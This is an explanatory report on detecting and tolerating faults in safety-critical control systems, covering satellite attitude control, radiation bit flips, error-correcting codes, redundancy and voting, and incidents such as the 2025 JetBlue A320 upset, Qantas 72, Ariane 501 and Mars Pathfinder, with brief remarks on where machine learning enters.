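# Detecting failures in safety-critical control systems, and what AI adds or removes

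## What a control computer does and how it can fail

A safety-critical control system is a computer, together with its sensors and motors, whose wrong behaviour can kill people, destroy a vehicle or end a mission. Such systems fly airliners, brake cars, shut down chemical reactors and keep satellites pointed in the right direction. Parts wear out, radiation disturbs memory and programmers make mistakes, so engineers also build in mechanisms that detect faults and limit the damage, known as fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). Some of these mechanisms now use machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Other machine learning programs control the system and need monitoring themselves.

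### One cycle of a control loop

Nearly every control system repeats the same cycle of measuring, estimating, deciding and acting. One example simple enough to work through by hand is InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite from universities in Würzburg and Berlin that went into orbit in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes its hardware and standard control law in enough detail to do so. The satellite repeats the cycle once a second.

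It starts with a gyroscope, which measures how fast the satellite is turning. A turning rate is not yet a direction, so the computer takes a known starting orientation and adds up the measured rotation second by second. The result is the state estimate, and everything downstream depends on it, because the computer has no other access to where the satellite really points. (InnoCube also has Sun sensors and a magnetometer, but combining them did not give an accurate enough continuous estimate, so the pointing experiments relied on the gyroscope alone.)

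Next comes the control law, a formula that turns the estimate into a torque. For a turn about a single axis, InnoCube's law reduces to

torque = −k_p · sin(θ/2) − k_d · (1 + sin²(θ/2)) · ω

where θ is the angle between the estimated and the wanted orientation, ω is the turning rate in radians per second, and the two constants are k_p = 0.00399 and k_d = 0.0149. The part with k_p pushes the satellite towards its target. The part with k_d is a brake, and it grows with speed.

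Suppose the satellite is at rest, 20 degrees off target. The formula gives a torque of about 0.0007 newton-metres, roughly a third of what one of its reaction wheels can deliver. A reaction wheel is a motor-driven wheel inside the satellite. When the motor spins it up one way, the satellite turns the other way. If the motor holds that torque for a second, the wheel's speed changes by about 117 revolutions per minute and the satellite is then turning at 0.93 degrees per second. The gyroscope now reads 0.93, the estimate moves to about 19.5 degrees, and the formula returns a smaller torque of 0.0004 newton-metres because its braking term now offsets part of the torque. The satellite reaches its target after a few dozen such cycles.

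### Fault, error and failure

If the gyroscope develops a defect and reads 0.1 degrees per second too high, the control law still brings the *measured* rate to zero, so the true rate settles at 0.1 degrees per second in the opposite direction. The satellite slowly turns away from its target, even though every number in the computer is consistent with it being motionless and on target.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, usually following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. A fault is the cause, here the defect in the gyroscope. An error is the wrong internal state that follows, here the false rate and the false orientation in memory. A failure is the event in which the system stops delivering correct service.

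How soon an error becomes a failure depends on the service. InnoCube's designers wanted to point a reflector at a laser station on the ground to within 17 degrees, and a drift of 0.1 degrees per second would reach that limit in 170 seconds. They also wanted to point navigation antennas away from the Earth, with a tolerance of about 90 degrees, which the same drift would take about 15 minutes to reach. Many errors never become failures, because the program may overwrite the bad value or never use it.

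Whether an event is called a fault or a failure also depends on the level of the system. The false reading is a failure of the gyroscope but a fault in the attitude control system. If attitude control then fails and the solar panels turn away from the Sun, that failure is a fault in the spacecraft as a whole.

The meaning of "error" varies between fields. NASA's draft fault management handbook (2012) defines it as the difference between the desired state and the estimated state. By that definition, a healthy satellite that has just received a command to turn 20 degrees has a 20-degree error, which the control loop is designed to remove. In this report, "error" has the meaning that Avižienis and colleagues gave it.

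### Random and systematic faults

The gyroscope's defect is a random hardware fault. Wear, chance or radiation causes such faults at unpredictable times. Radiation can also turn a stored 0 into a 1, which engineers call a bit flip. Across thousands of parts, random faults are regular enough for an engineer to assign them a rate, such as one per hundred thousand hours. Duplication helps because two working gyroscopes will seldom break in the same hour.

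An example of the other kind involves a detail that the formula above left out. The computer stores an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers, and every orientation has two equally valid sets, one the negative of the other. InnoCube's full control law therefore multiplies the push by the sign of one of the four numbers. Without that factor, the law works correctly for one set but pushes the satellite away from the target for the other, so a satellite 20 degrees off turns 340 degrees the long way round to reach it.

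A programmer who forgot the factor would have introduced a systematic fault, a mistake in requirements, design or code that is present in every copy of the system. It would stay dormant in every test that started from the convenient set of numbers. A spare computer running the same program would not help, because it would command the same wrong torque in the same second. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical channels are adequate against physical faults, assuming hardware components fail independently, but that the channels need separate designs to protect against design faults that the same input triggers every time.

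A mistake of this sort also doesn't have a failure rate in the way a gyroscope does. It takes effect whenever its condition arises and never otherwise, so any rate measures how often the condition arises rather than wear. Such a mistake is also one source of common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several redundant parts together. Other sources include the failure of a shared power supply and a fire in one equipment bay.

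### Detection, isolation and recovery

NASA defines detection as determining that something unexpected has happened, isolation as narrowing down where its cause may lie, and recovery as restoring the functions the system needs to meet its original goals or reduced ones.

The drifting satellite's fault is hard to detect because the loop's own numbers all agree, so no check on them alone will find it. Detection needs a second source of information, such as a Sun sensor. A program can calculate from the estimated orientation where the Sun should appear and compare that with where the sensor finds it. Engineers call the difference a residual. A residual that keeps growing shows that something is wrong, but the program needs a third reading, perhaps from the magnetometer, to determine whether the gyroscope or the Sun sensor is faulty. It makes sense to switch to a spare only after that. InnoCube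 carries a spare attitude-control board with its own gyroscope, and the board stays off until it is needed.

Some protections respond to a fault before its cause is known. NASA's *Fault Protection*, a note on recommended design practice, describes one that most spacecraft have. If the supply voltage stays below a set value for a set time, the hardware disconnects every non-essential load. The response is the same whether the cause is a short circuit or an overload, so engineers can diagnose the fault later.

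A control computer often has to respond to a failure before a deadline. The handbook calls the time available "time to criticality", which is how long a failure's effects take to spread from where they begin to the point where the system irrevocably loses an objective. If missing the laser station counted as such a loss, the drifting satellite would have a total of 170 seconds to detect the fault, isolate it and recover. *HR-37*, a NASA requirement for spacecraft that carry people, states that some catastrophic faults will happen too fast to be detected or isolated in time, and that recovery is not always possible even after a fault has been detected and isolated. When recovery is impossible, isolating the faulty part has to be enough on its own to prevent the catastrophe.

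A detector can miss a fault or raise a false alarm, and reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. With the limit on the Sun-sensor residual at 5 degrees, the alarm comes after 50 seconds of drift and leaves two minutes to act. At 15 degrees, it comes after 150 seconds and leaves 20 seconds. But noise will trip the lower limit more often. A check that runs every second runs 86,400 times a day, so with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise one about every twelve days. A spacecraft with a thousand such checks would have about 86 false alarms a day, too many for the checks to be useful. Designers therefore often require several bad readings in a row, as the voltage protection does with its set time, although this delays the alarm by seconds.

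### Stopping safely and carrying on

How much harm a false alarm does depends mostly on whether the system can stop safely, as an industrial press can. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, and many machines can achieve this by switching off. The InnoCube satellite in a quiet orbit is close to fail-safe. When its experimental controller misbehaves, a separate program turns the controller off and the satellite idles, so a false alarm means losing an afternoon's experiment.

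An aircraft in the air has no such option, and neither does the Parker Solar Probe, a NASA spacecraft launched in 2018 on an orbit that passes within 4 million miles of the Sun's surface. The probe must keep its heat shield between its body and the Sun, and during many of the passes it cannot contact the ground. *Integrating Reliability Engineering with Fault Management to Create Resilient Space Systems* (Jones, Fretz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the design allows for this. The spacecraft has redundant equipment so that it can control its attitude, the angle of its solar panels and its cooling system without interruption. If the onboard programs can trace a fault to one subsystem, the response is limited to that subsystem and operations continue. Any of nine critical conditions, including excessive sunlight on the wrong surfaces and a low battery, sends the spacecraft into a safe mode,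 a minimal state in which it still points its shield at the Sun but otherwise does little until people can diagnose the fault.

The same vehicle can belong to either group at different times. *Mission Design and Operations for Critical Events*, a NASA report, lists sequences that must succeed for the mission to reach its goals, such as insertion into orbit around a planet or the opening of a parachute during landing. During months of cruise, a false alarm is only a nuisance, because the probe can safely stop what it is doing. If a false alarm interrupts the orbit-insertion burn, the probe may fly past its destination, ending the mission.

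### How severity sets the allowed failure rate

No system is free of failures, so regulators ask how often each kind may happen. In civil aviation the answer depends on the consequences. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes guidance for large airliners in which the allowed rate falls as severity rises. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
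|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion or less |

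The one-in-a-billion figure came from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, preparing to certify Concorde, estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That left one per ten million hours for all system failures together. The authority then assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred distinct ways to fail catastrophically, and divided by a hundred to get one per billion. The limit therefore applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, not to the accident rate of the whole airplane.

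A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than any test programme, so engineers calculate such low failure rates by multiplying the probabilities of separate failures. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in a one-hour flight is one in ten billion, well within the limit. This result depends heavily on the failures being independent. If just one channel failure in a thousand has a cause that also disables the other channel, the chance of losing both rises to about one in a hundred million, ten times the limit.

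The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and it counts a set of failures as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Independence is also lost when a spare fails unnoticed, so one accepted rule limits how long such a failure may stay hidden. The failure rate times the interval between checks should not exceed one in a thousand, so a part that fails once in 100,000 hours should be checked at least every 100 hours.

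The failure-rate calculations do not cover design mistakes. According to the guidance, exhaustive testing can still find them in simple systems. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the applicant relies on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing, reviewing and checking requirements, designs and code, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. This argument from how people built the system may be a good one, and the safety record of airliners supports it, but it is a different kind of evidence from a measured failure rate.

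Failures on uncrewed spacecraft also have severity classes, but these rank what the mission would lose. For Parker, according to Jones and colleagues, "catastrophic" includes loss of the spacecraft, and "critical" means the loss of three or more mission objectives. Their scheme has a separate label for failures of the monitoring equipment, which could lead to either result if a hazard is missed.

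### Neural networks, and where AI enters

Much of today's machine learning uses neural networks, which are functions built from many small steps of the same form. Each step multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as replacing negative values with zero. The steps are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer become inputs to the next. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them little by little until the network's outputs score well on examples or in a simulator.

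InnoCube has flown such a network in place of the formula given earlier. The network takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the turning rate, the wheel speeds and the magnetic field, many of them for both the current second and the previous one, and returns three wheel torques. It learned by trial and error in simulation, a method called reinforcement learning. An engineer can explain that a larger k_d in the formula means stronger braking, but the individual weights in a network can seldom be explained this way.

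Djebko and colleagues also note that neural networks in general do well between the cases they trained on and tend to fail beyond them. The InnoCube team therefore varied the simulated satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent on each axis during training. A component's operating domain is the range of conditions for which designers have built, trained and tested it. A network that behaves badly at some point inside that domain, or just past its edge, has a systematic fault by the definition above, because every copy has the same weights. Reviewers cannot find such a fault by looking for a wrong line of code, because there isn't one.

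AI is used for much more than steering. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) surveys its uses in spacecraft design and data analysis on the ground, fault detection in orbit, and navigation in deep space. Three places where AI is used matter for the safety of control systems. One is telemetry, the measurements that a vehicle records about itself and sends to its operators. A learned anomaly detector flags stretches of telemetry that look unlike normal operation. Like other detectors, it can miss faults and raise false alarms.

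Engineers can also use AI in their desk work. The Parker team kept a spreadsheet of every way each part might fail, with causes, effects and severity. Language models (neural networks trained on text) can help draft or check such documents, or look for mistakes in code. A wrong answer does no harm until somebody accepts it, but it can then leave a systematic fault in the finished vehicle.

The third place is the control law itself. On InnoCube, a wrong output from the network becomes a wheel torque within the same one-second cycle, before anyone has time to check it.

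## How hardware faults are caught

Safety-critical control systems have layers of protection against random hardware faults, and each layer catches some faults that the one below it misses. Error-correcting codes repair flipped bits in memory, tests find broken circuits, and extra processors expose wrong results. Bit flips are the simplest example because they leave a wrong value in the computer without doing lasting damage.

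### How a particle flips a bit

Fast computer memory stores each bit in a tiny circuit with two halves. When one half's output is at a high voltage, it forces the other's output low, and that low output keeps the first one high. One arrangement stands for 1 and the reverse for 0.

Cosmic rays, fast particles from outside the solar system, hit the upper atmosphere and produce showers of neutrons. Most neutrons pass through a chip without effect, but occasionally one strikes a silicon nucleus and knocks out charged fragments, which free a burst of electrons. If enough of that charge collects at the high-voltage side of a memory circuit, the voltage there drops for a fraction of a nanosecond. If the drop lasts long enough for the other side to respond, the circuit flips to the opposite state. The chip still works, and the next write to that bit succeeds.

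This happens often enough to measure in flight. Dyer, Ryden and colleagues list several cases in *Space weather radiation impacts and mitigation for aircraft*. In one, a 1996 experiment by the aircraft maker Saab recorded about one upset every 200 flight hours in half a megabyte of memory. At that rate, a gigabyte would have about ten upsets an hour. They also mention an autopilot that developed a fault every 200 flight hours. The faults varied with altitude and latitude, as cosmic radiation does, and the designers changed the autopilot.

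### Codes that find and repair a flipped bit

The defence that needs the least extra hardware is a parity bit. The memory stores one extra bit with each group of data bits, chosen to make the total number of 1s even. The group 1011 has three 1s, so its parity bit is 1. If any one of the five bits flips, the count becomes odd and the next read raises an alarm. The alarm doesn't show which bit flipped, so the computer has to fetch the value from somewhere else or restart. Two flips in the same group leave the count even, so the check doesn't detect them.

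A Hamming code also locates the flipped bit, using several parity bits that cover overlapping groups of positions. Storing 1011 takes seven positions, with parity bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 and the data in the rest. The parity bit at position 1 makes the number of 1s even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The one at position 2 does the same for 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 for 4, 5, 6 and 7.

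| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data |
| Stored | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| After a flip at position 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the next read, the memory hardware counts the 1s in each group again. Positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 hold two 1s, so that check passes. Positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 hold three, and positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 hold one, so both of those checks fail. Adding the positions of the failed check bits gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the flipped bit, and the hardware inverts that bit. The sum always locates a single flip because each position belongs to exactly those groups whose check-bit positions add up to it.

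This code fails when two bits flip. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, the checks at 1 and 4 fail, and the hardware flips position 5, which was correct. The data then read 0101, with three of the four bits wrong, and every check passes. Designers therefore usually add one more parity bit over the whole word. A single flip makes the overall count of 1s odd. Two flips leave it even while some of the group checks fail, and the hardware then reports an uncorrectable error. For a 64-bit word, the full scheme takes eight extra bits.

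The hardware detects a flip only when something reads the word, so a rarely used word may suffer a second flip before anything corrects the first. Memory scrubbing reduces this risk by reading through all of memory at regular intervals and writing back corrected values. At ten flips an hour, a gigabyte left unscrubbed for a year would end up with about 30 words containing two flips. With hourly scrubbing, two flips would land in the same word between scrubs about once in 300 years.

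That estimate assumes that each particle flips one bit, but 2 percent of the upsets in the Saab experiment involved several. At ten upsets an hour, that is one multiple flip every five hours, so coincidences between separate particles seem unimportant by comparison. Chip designers can protect against multiple flips by assigning neighbouring memory circuits to different words, so that a cluster of flips becomes a single, correctable flip in each of several words.

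Scrubbing also matters for field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose internal wiring depends on settings held in memory, because a bit flip in those settings changes the circuit. Airways Magazine's *How Solar Storms and Cosmic Radiation Impact Aircraft Maintenance Operations* cites 2022 research in which such flips persisted until scrubbing or a full reload rewrote the bit.

Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that error-correcting memory does not protect the processor's own registers and working memory. The landing gear software for the Airbus A380, which Daniels helped write, had a further layer of protection. It kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. The inverted copy helps detect faults that affect all three in the same way. If a power disturbance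 sets everything to zero, for example, the two plain copies still agree, but the third is no longer their inverse.

### Tests and watchdog timers

Computers use built-in tests to find damaged hardware, including faults that an error-checking code for memory cannot detect, such as a burnt-out output circuit. Most of these tests run at power-on. The computer writes alternating 0s and 1s into memory and reads them back to find stuck bits. It works through a calculation with a known answer, and it sends a signal to an output and measures the result through an input. It can also add up the numbers that make up its program and compare the total with a stored one. In flight, it can run only tests that don't disturb the control loop, usually in the spare time at the end of a cycle.

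A particle can upset a test, so the aviation guidance that Daniels summarises recommends repeating a failed test before declaring a failure. A harder problem is that a bit flip leaves nothing for a later test to find, so an airline may remove a computer after a fault and the workshop may find nothing wrong with it. Dyer and colleagues recommend putting such units in a neutron beam to see whether the fault recurs.

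A flipped bit can also send the processor to the wrong instruction and leave it in an endless loop. Built-in tests are no use then, because they are part of the program that has stopped running properly. A watchdog timer is a separate counter, preferably with its own clock, that counts down. The program resets the timer once per cycle, and if the timer reaches zero, it restarts the processor. For a control loop with a one-second cycle, such as the InnoCube satellite's, a designer might set the timer to three seconds, so that one slow cycle does not cause a restart.

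It is safer to reset the watchdog only after every essential task has finished. A small routine that resets it automatically every second may keep running while the control calculation hangs. Some watchdogs also trigger on a reset that comes too early, which catches a program that is skipping part of its work. But a watchdog checks only timing, so a program that calculates the wrong torque on schedule will never trigger it.

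### Two processors, or three

To detect a wrong value, a system needs something to compare it with. One common design runs the same program on two processors with the same inputs and compares their outputs. Some pairs run in lockstep, with their outputs compared at every tick of the processor clock. One processor may run a few ticks behind the other, so that a brief dip in the power supply affects them at different points in the calculation.

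When the outputs differ, the comparator cannot identify which processor is wrong, so it blocks both to avoid sending a bad command. This means that a failure in either processor stops the pair. If each has a 99 percent chance of working throughout a mission, the chance that both do is 98 percent, so the pair stops about twice as often as a single processor would. That is acceptable for a machine that can stop safely, or for an aircraft with a second pair ready to take over.

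With three processors, the system can carry on. All three channels do the same calculation, and a voter passes on any value that at least two of them agree on. Let r be the probability that one channel works throughout the mission. All three work with probability r³. Exactly two work with probability 3r²(1 − r), because any of the three could be the one that fails. The system works in either case, so its reliability is

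R = r³ + 3r²(1 − r) = 3r² − 2r³

At r = 0.99, R is about 0.9997, so voting cuts the probability of failure from 0.01 for a single channel to about 0.0003. At r = 0.9 the reduction is proportionally smaller, from 0.1 to 0.028. At r = 0.5 voting makes no difference, and below that it lowers reliability, because two failed channels are then more likely than two working ones. At r = 0.4, for instance, R is 0.35.

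A channel that would probably survive a short mission can be more likely than not to fail during a long one. If a channel fails at a constant rate of once in 100,000 hours, its chance of lasting the mission drops to one half at about 69,000 hours, or nearly eight years. On a spacecraft that nobody can repair, simple three-way voting with these channels would be more reliable than a single computer on a five-year mission but less reliable on a ten-year one. One remedy is to switch to a single working channel after the first failure instead of waiting for a second.

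The formula assumes that faults in different channels are independent. If 1 percent of each channel's failure probability comes from causes that disable all three at once, the system's failure probability rises by a third, to 0.0004. A mistake in software that all three share is the extreme case.

The calculation also assumes that the voter never fails. If the voter has a 0.1 percent chance of failing, the total failure probability is 0.13 percent, and most of it comes from the voter. Designers therefore keep voters very simple or install three voters as well.

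Voting is harder with measurements than with calculations because healthy sensors always differ slightly, while healthy processors given identical inputs produce identical results. With three sensors, a design can use the middle reading, which a single faulty sensor cannot shift far. Or it can reject a reading that differs too much from the others for too long, but then the designers must set limits for both the difference and its duration.

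### Diagnostic coverage

Engineers describe the quality of a set of tests by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous faults that the tests catch. A dangerous fault is one that could stop the system from doing its safety job. A fault that merely shuts down a machine when nothing was wrong counts as safe. Each fault counts in proportion to its rate:

coverage = rate of dangerous faults that the tests detect ÷ rate of all dangerous faults

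Suppose a controller develops a dangerous fault once every 100,000 hours. Three quarters of these faults are in memory, where tests catch 99 percent, and a quarter are in the output circuits, where tests catch 60 percent. The coverage, or share of dangerous faults caught, is 0.75 × 0.99 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 89 percent, so a dangerous fault goes undetected about once every 930,000 hours. Perfect memory tests would raise the coverage only to 90 percent, so further effort should go into testing the output circuits.

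Coverage also determines whether a spare computer is worth having, since the system switches to the spare only if it detects that the first one has failed. With two computers of r = 0.99 and a perfect switch between them, the system fails with probability 0.0011 if the tests catch 90 percent of failures, which is nearly four times the probability for three-way voting. If the tests catch 99 percent, the probability falls to 0.0002, lower than for three-way voting. The two designs are equally reliable at about 98 percent coverage.

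A claim of 98 percent coverage is hard to check, though, because the estimate leaves out any fault that nobody thought of. Engineers estimate coverage by listing the ways each component can fail, or by injecting faults and counting how many the tests detect.

### The A320 upset of 30 October 2025

JetBlue flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the pitch after four or five seconds. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 22 of the 124 people on board suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

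The suspected part was an elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), one of two on an A320 that move the surfaces controlling pitch and roll. According to the airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, flight recorder data pointed to ELAC 2, and mechanics replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down probably happened during a switchover between ELACs. If so, the aircraft's fault detection may have worked but acted too late to protect the passengers, though the official accounts don't establish that sequence.

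On 28 November Airbus sent airlines an urgent alert. Airbus' *ATA 27* (2025) reported that one version of the computer, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to radiation from solar flares when it ran the L104 software standard. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Earlier software on the same hardware did not have the problem, so Airbus told airlines to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight. European and US regulators made this mandatory the same day.

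The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service. The repair was quick for most of them. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 aircraft in the US needed it and that each would take three hours and $255 in labour. Some older aircraft needed replacement hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. In Australia, Jetstar cancelled around 90 flights, according to ANSTO's *When solar radiation grounds our planes*. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for repair by 1 December.

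Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the 30 October event had shown that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. Space-weather scientists Ryden and Dyer (2025) found this odd. They noted in *Expert comment* that radiation at cruising altitude was normal that day, and that the large solar event came on 11 November, when levels briefly reached almost ten times normal. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC agreed in *Single Event Upset*. No burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, so a cosmic ray is the more likely cause.

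The two accounts may be compatible, since Airbus described what solar radiation could do without saying that it caused the fault on this flight. Either kind of particle flips a bit in much the same way, and the same repair protects against both. But the problem would return more often if cosmic rays were the cause, because they arrive on every flight, while large solar events are rare. At the rate Saab measured, a fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day with half a megabyte of similar memory, would have about 240 upsets a day. Nearly all of these must be harmless or corrected, or pilots would see far more incidents like this one.

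The rules also depend on the source of the particle. European guidance on radiation effects, which Dyer and colleagues quote, deals with normal radiation levels and leaves solar flares to warnings and changes of route. If a cosmic ray upset the JetBlue aircraft on an ordinary day, the guidance already covers those conditions. Solar events are a separate gap, and according to Dyer and colleagues, the international advisory service issued no radiation warning on 11 November. They put the upset rate in a storm like that of February 1956 at about 4,200 per gigabyte per hour. Because double flips increase with the square of the rate, an hourly scrub would then let a double flip through about every 14 hours, even if every particle flipped only a single bit.

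The evidence that a particle was involved is indirect. SIDC describes how Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft computers and hydraulics, and ruled out every scenario except a bit flip. This is a reasonable way to investigate a fault that leaves no trace, but it depends on the investigators having thought of every alternative.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which leads the investigation, is more cautious. Its account, reproduced in NTSB Reports' *Gulf Of America, GM*, does not mention radiation. Investigators were present when Thales, which made the computers, examined the two ELACs, but the account gives no results. It says only that a preliminary Airbus assessment identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor. In July 2026 the European regulator replaced its emergency order with a permanent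 one, EASA's *ATA 27* (2026), which still bans L104 but allows other, later ELACs. The permanent order still calls an ELAC malfunction a "possible contributing factor".

Neither the NTSB nor Airbus has explained publicly what was wrong with L104. Daniels suspects that it added a function whose output the computer's other channel did not cross-check, and that it lacked protections such as triple copies of critical data. Daniels calls this a guess, but it fits the one firm clue, that changing the software was enough to remove the vulnerability from the same hardware.

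### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330, Qantas flight 72, pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. The A330 has three units that supply its flight control computers with air data, including the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down when the angle nears that point. That day one of the three units was sending brief spikes of false data.

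The final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), which SIDC quotes, attributes the dive to the combination of that faulty unit and a "design limitation" in the flight control computers' software. When one reading jumped away from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then returned to live data, so a single short spike had no effect. But if a second spike arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers treated it as a real measurement and commanded a dive to recover from a stall that was not happening.

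The other two units were working, so the middle of the three readings would have been right throughout. An engineer who tested the computers with one spike at a time would have seen them catch every one, and might have concluded that they caught all faults of this kind. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm.

Dyer, who advised the investigation, told Space.com in *Struck by a cosmic ray* that investigators never found the fundamental cause of the unit's spikes, though he suspects a particle strike. But the false data came from outside the flight control computers, so error-correcting memory inside them could not have repaired it. The A330's redundant computers could not outvote the mistake either, because they all handled the spikes the same way.

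## Why software faults slip past duplicated computers

Duplicated computers on the first Ariane 5 rocket shared a software fault, as did the A330's computers on Qantas flight 72. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its launch on 4 June 1996.

### Ariane 501

The Ariane 5 rocket measured its orientation and movement with two inertial reference units, each with its own sensors and computer. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a backup, with identical hardware and software. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs what happened from telemetry and from the memory of both units, which searchers recovered near the launch pad.

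About 37 seconds after the engine start command, the spare unit tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number was too large, so the processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an instruction. The specification required a unit in that state to report a failure, save its data and shut down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. Because the spare had already stopped, the main computer could not switch to it and kept reading the active unit's output, which was now a diagnostic pattern. The main computer treated this pattern as flight data and swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

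The calculation that failed served only to align the unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, a feature designed to let Ariane 4, the previous rocket, restart its countdown quickly after a late hold. Launch crews had used that feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept the software the same.

Engineers had looked for this kind of fault. They checked every operation that could raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three alone, both to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and because they reasoned that those variables were physically limited or had a large margin. That reasoning held on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the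 unit on it. A ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault, but the project's full-flight simulations used software models in place of the real units.

The board blamed a habit of designing only for random hardware failures. Shutting down a unit and using the spare makes sense if a component has broken, but here it switched off two healthy units. The board wanted sensors to keep sending their best available data, and engineers to assume that software is faulty until they have shown otherwise. The advice about sensors carries a risk, because a unit that is really broken can keep sending wrong data that other computers act on, as the air data unit on the Qantas flight did.

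### Mars Pathfinder

Restarting a computer clears a bit flip, but a software fault comes back whenever the conditions that trigger it do. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within days its only computer began restarting itself. The Associated Press' *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break* reported that the computer had reset for the second time in just over three days, and that a spokeswoman compared it to a personal computer asked to do too many things at once.

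*What really happened on Mars?* (Jones, 1997), a summary of a conference talk, is the best-known explanation of the Mars Pathfinder resets and attributes them to a watchdog timer. Glenn Reeves, who led the flight software team, replied to Jones a week later with a more exact account. A software task did the watchdog's job by checking eight times a second that another task had met its deadline.

The computer always ran the most urgent task that was ready. A high-priority task distributed data from the instruments, and a low-priority task handled weather measurements. Both sometimes needed the same internal list, which each task locked while using it. Occasionally, medium-priority tasks interrupted the weather task while it held the lock. The distribution task then had to wait until the medium-priority tasks finished and the weather task released the lock. When the checking task next ran, it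 found the distribution task unfinished and reset the computer. Engineers call this priority inversion, because less urgent work holds up more urgent work.

The resets did not erase data already collected, but each one ended that day's remaining activities. To find the cause, the team repeated the same activities in the laboratory while recording task switches and locks. Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* that they reproduced and diagnosed the problem in under 18 hours. They fixed it by changing a setting so that a task holding a lock temporarily inherits the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The setting affected other locks too, so the team tested the change extensively before sending it to Mars.

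The team had seen the reset before landing but could not reproduce it. Jones reports that the engineers attributed it to a hardware glitch. Reeves denies that they dismissed it and says they gave it a lower priority because the landing software mattered more and the spacecraft could survive a reset. Either way, a software fault that depends on timing is easy to mistake for a random one. According to a NASA engineer quoted in *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997), engineers had tested the tasks at high data rates but not all at once, and the radio link from Mars turned out to be faster than the best case they had tested.

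### Do separately written programs fail separately?

If identical programs fail together, one remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write different programs to the same specification and the programs vote. This works as well as redundant hardware only if the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. All 27 then ran on the same million random cases, and the experimenters counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 results differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

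Each version was reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of cases. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. They did so in 1,255, including two cases in which eight versions failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, which is too large to be due to chance.

Voting still helped. According to figures that Knight and Leveson published later, single versions averaged about 700 failures per million cases, and groups of three averaged about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about one.

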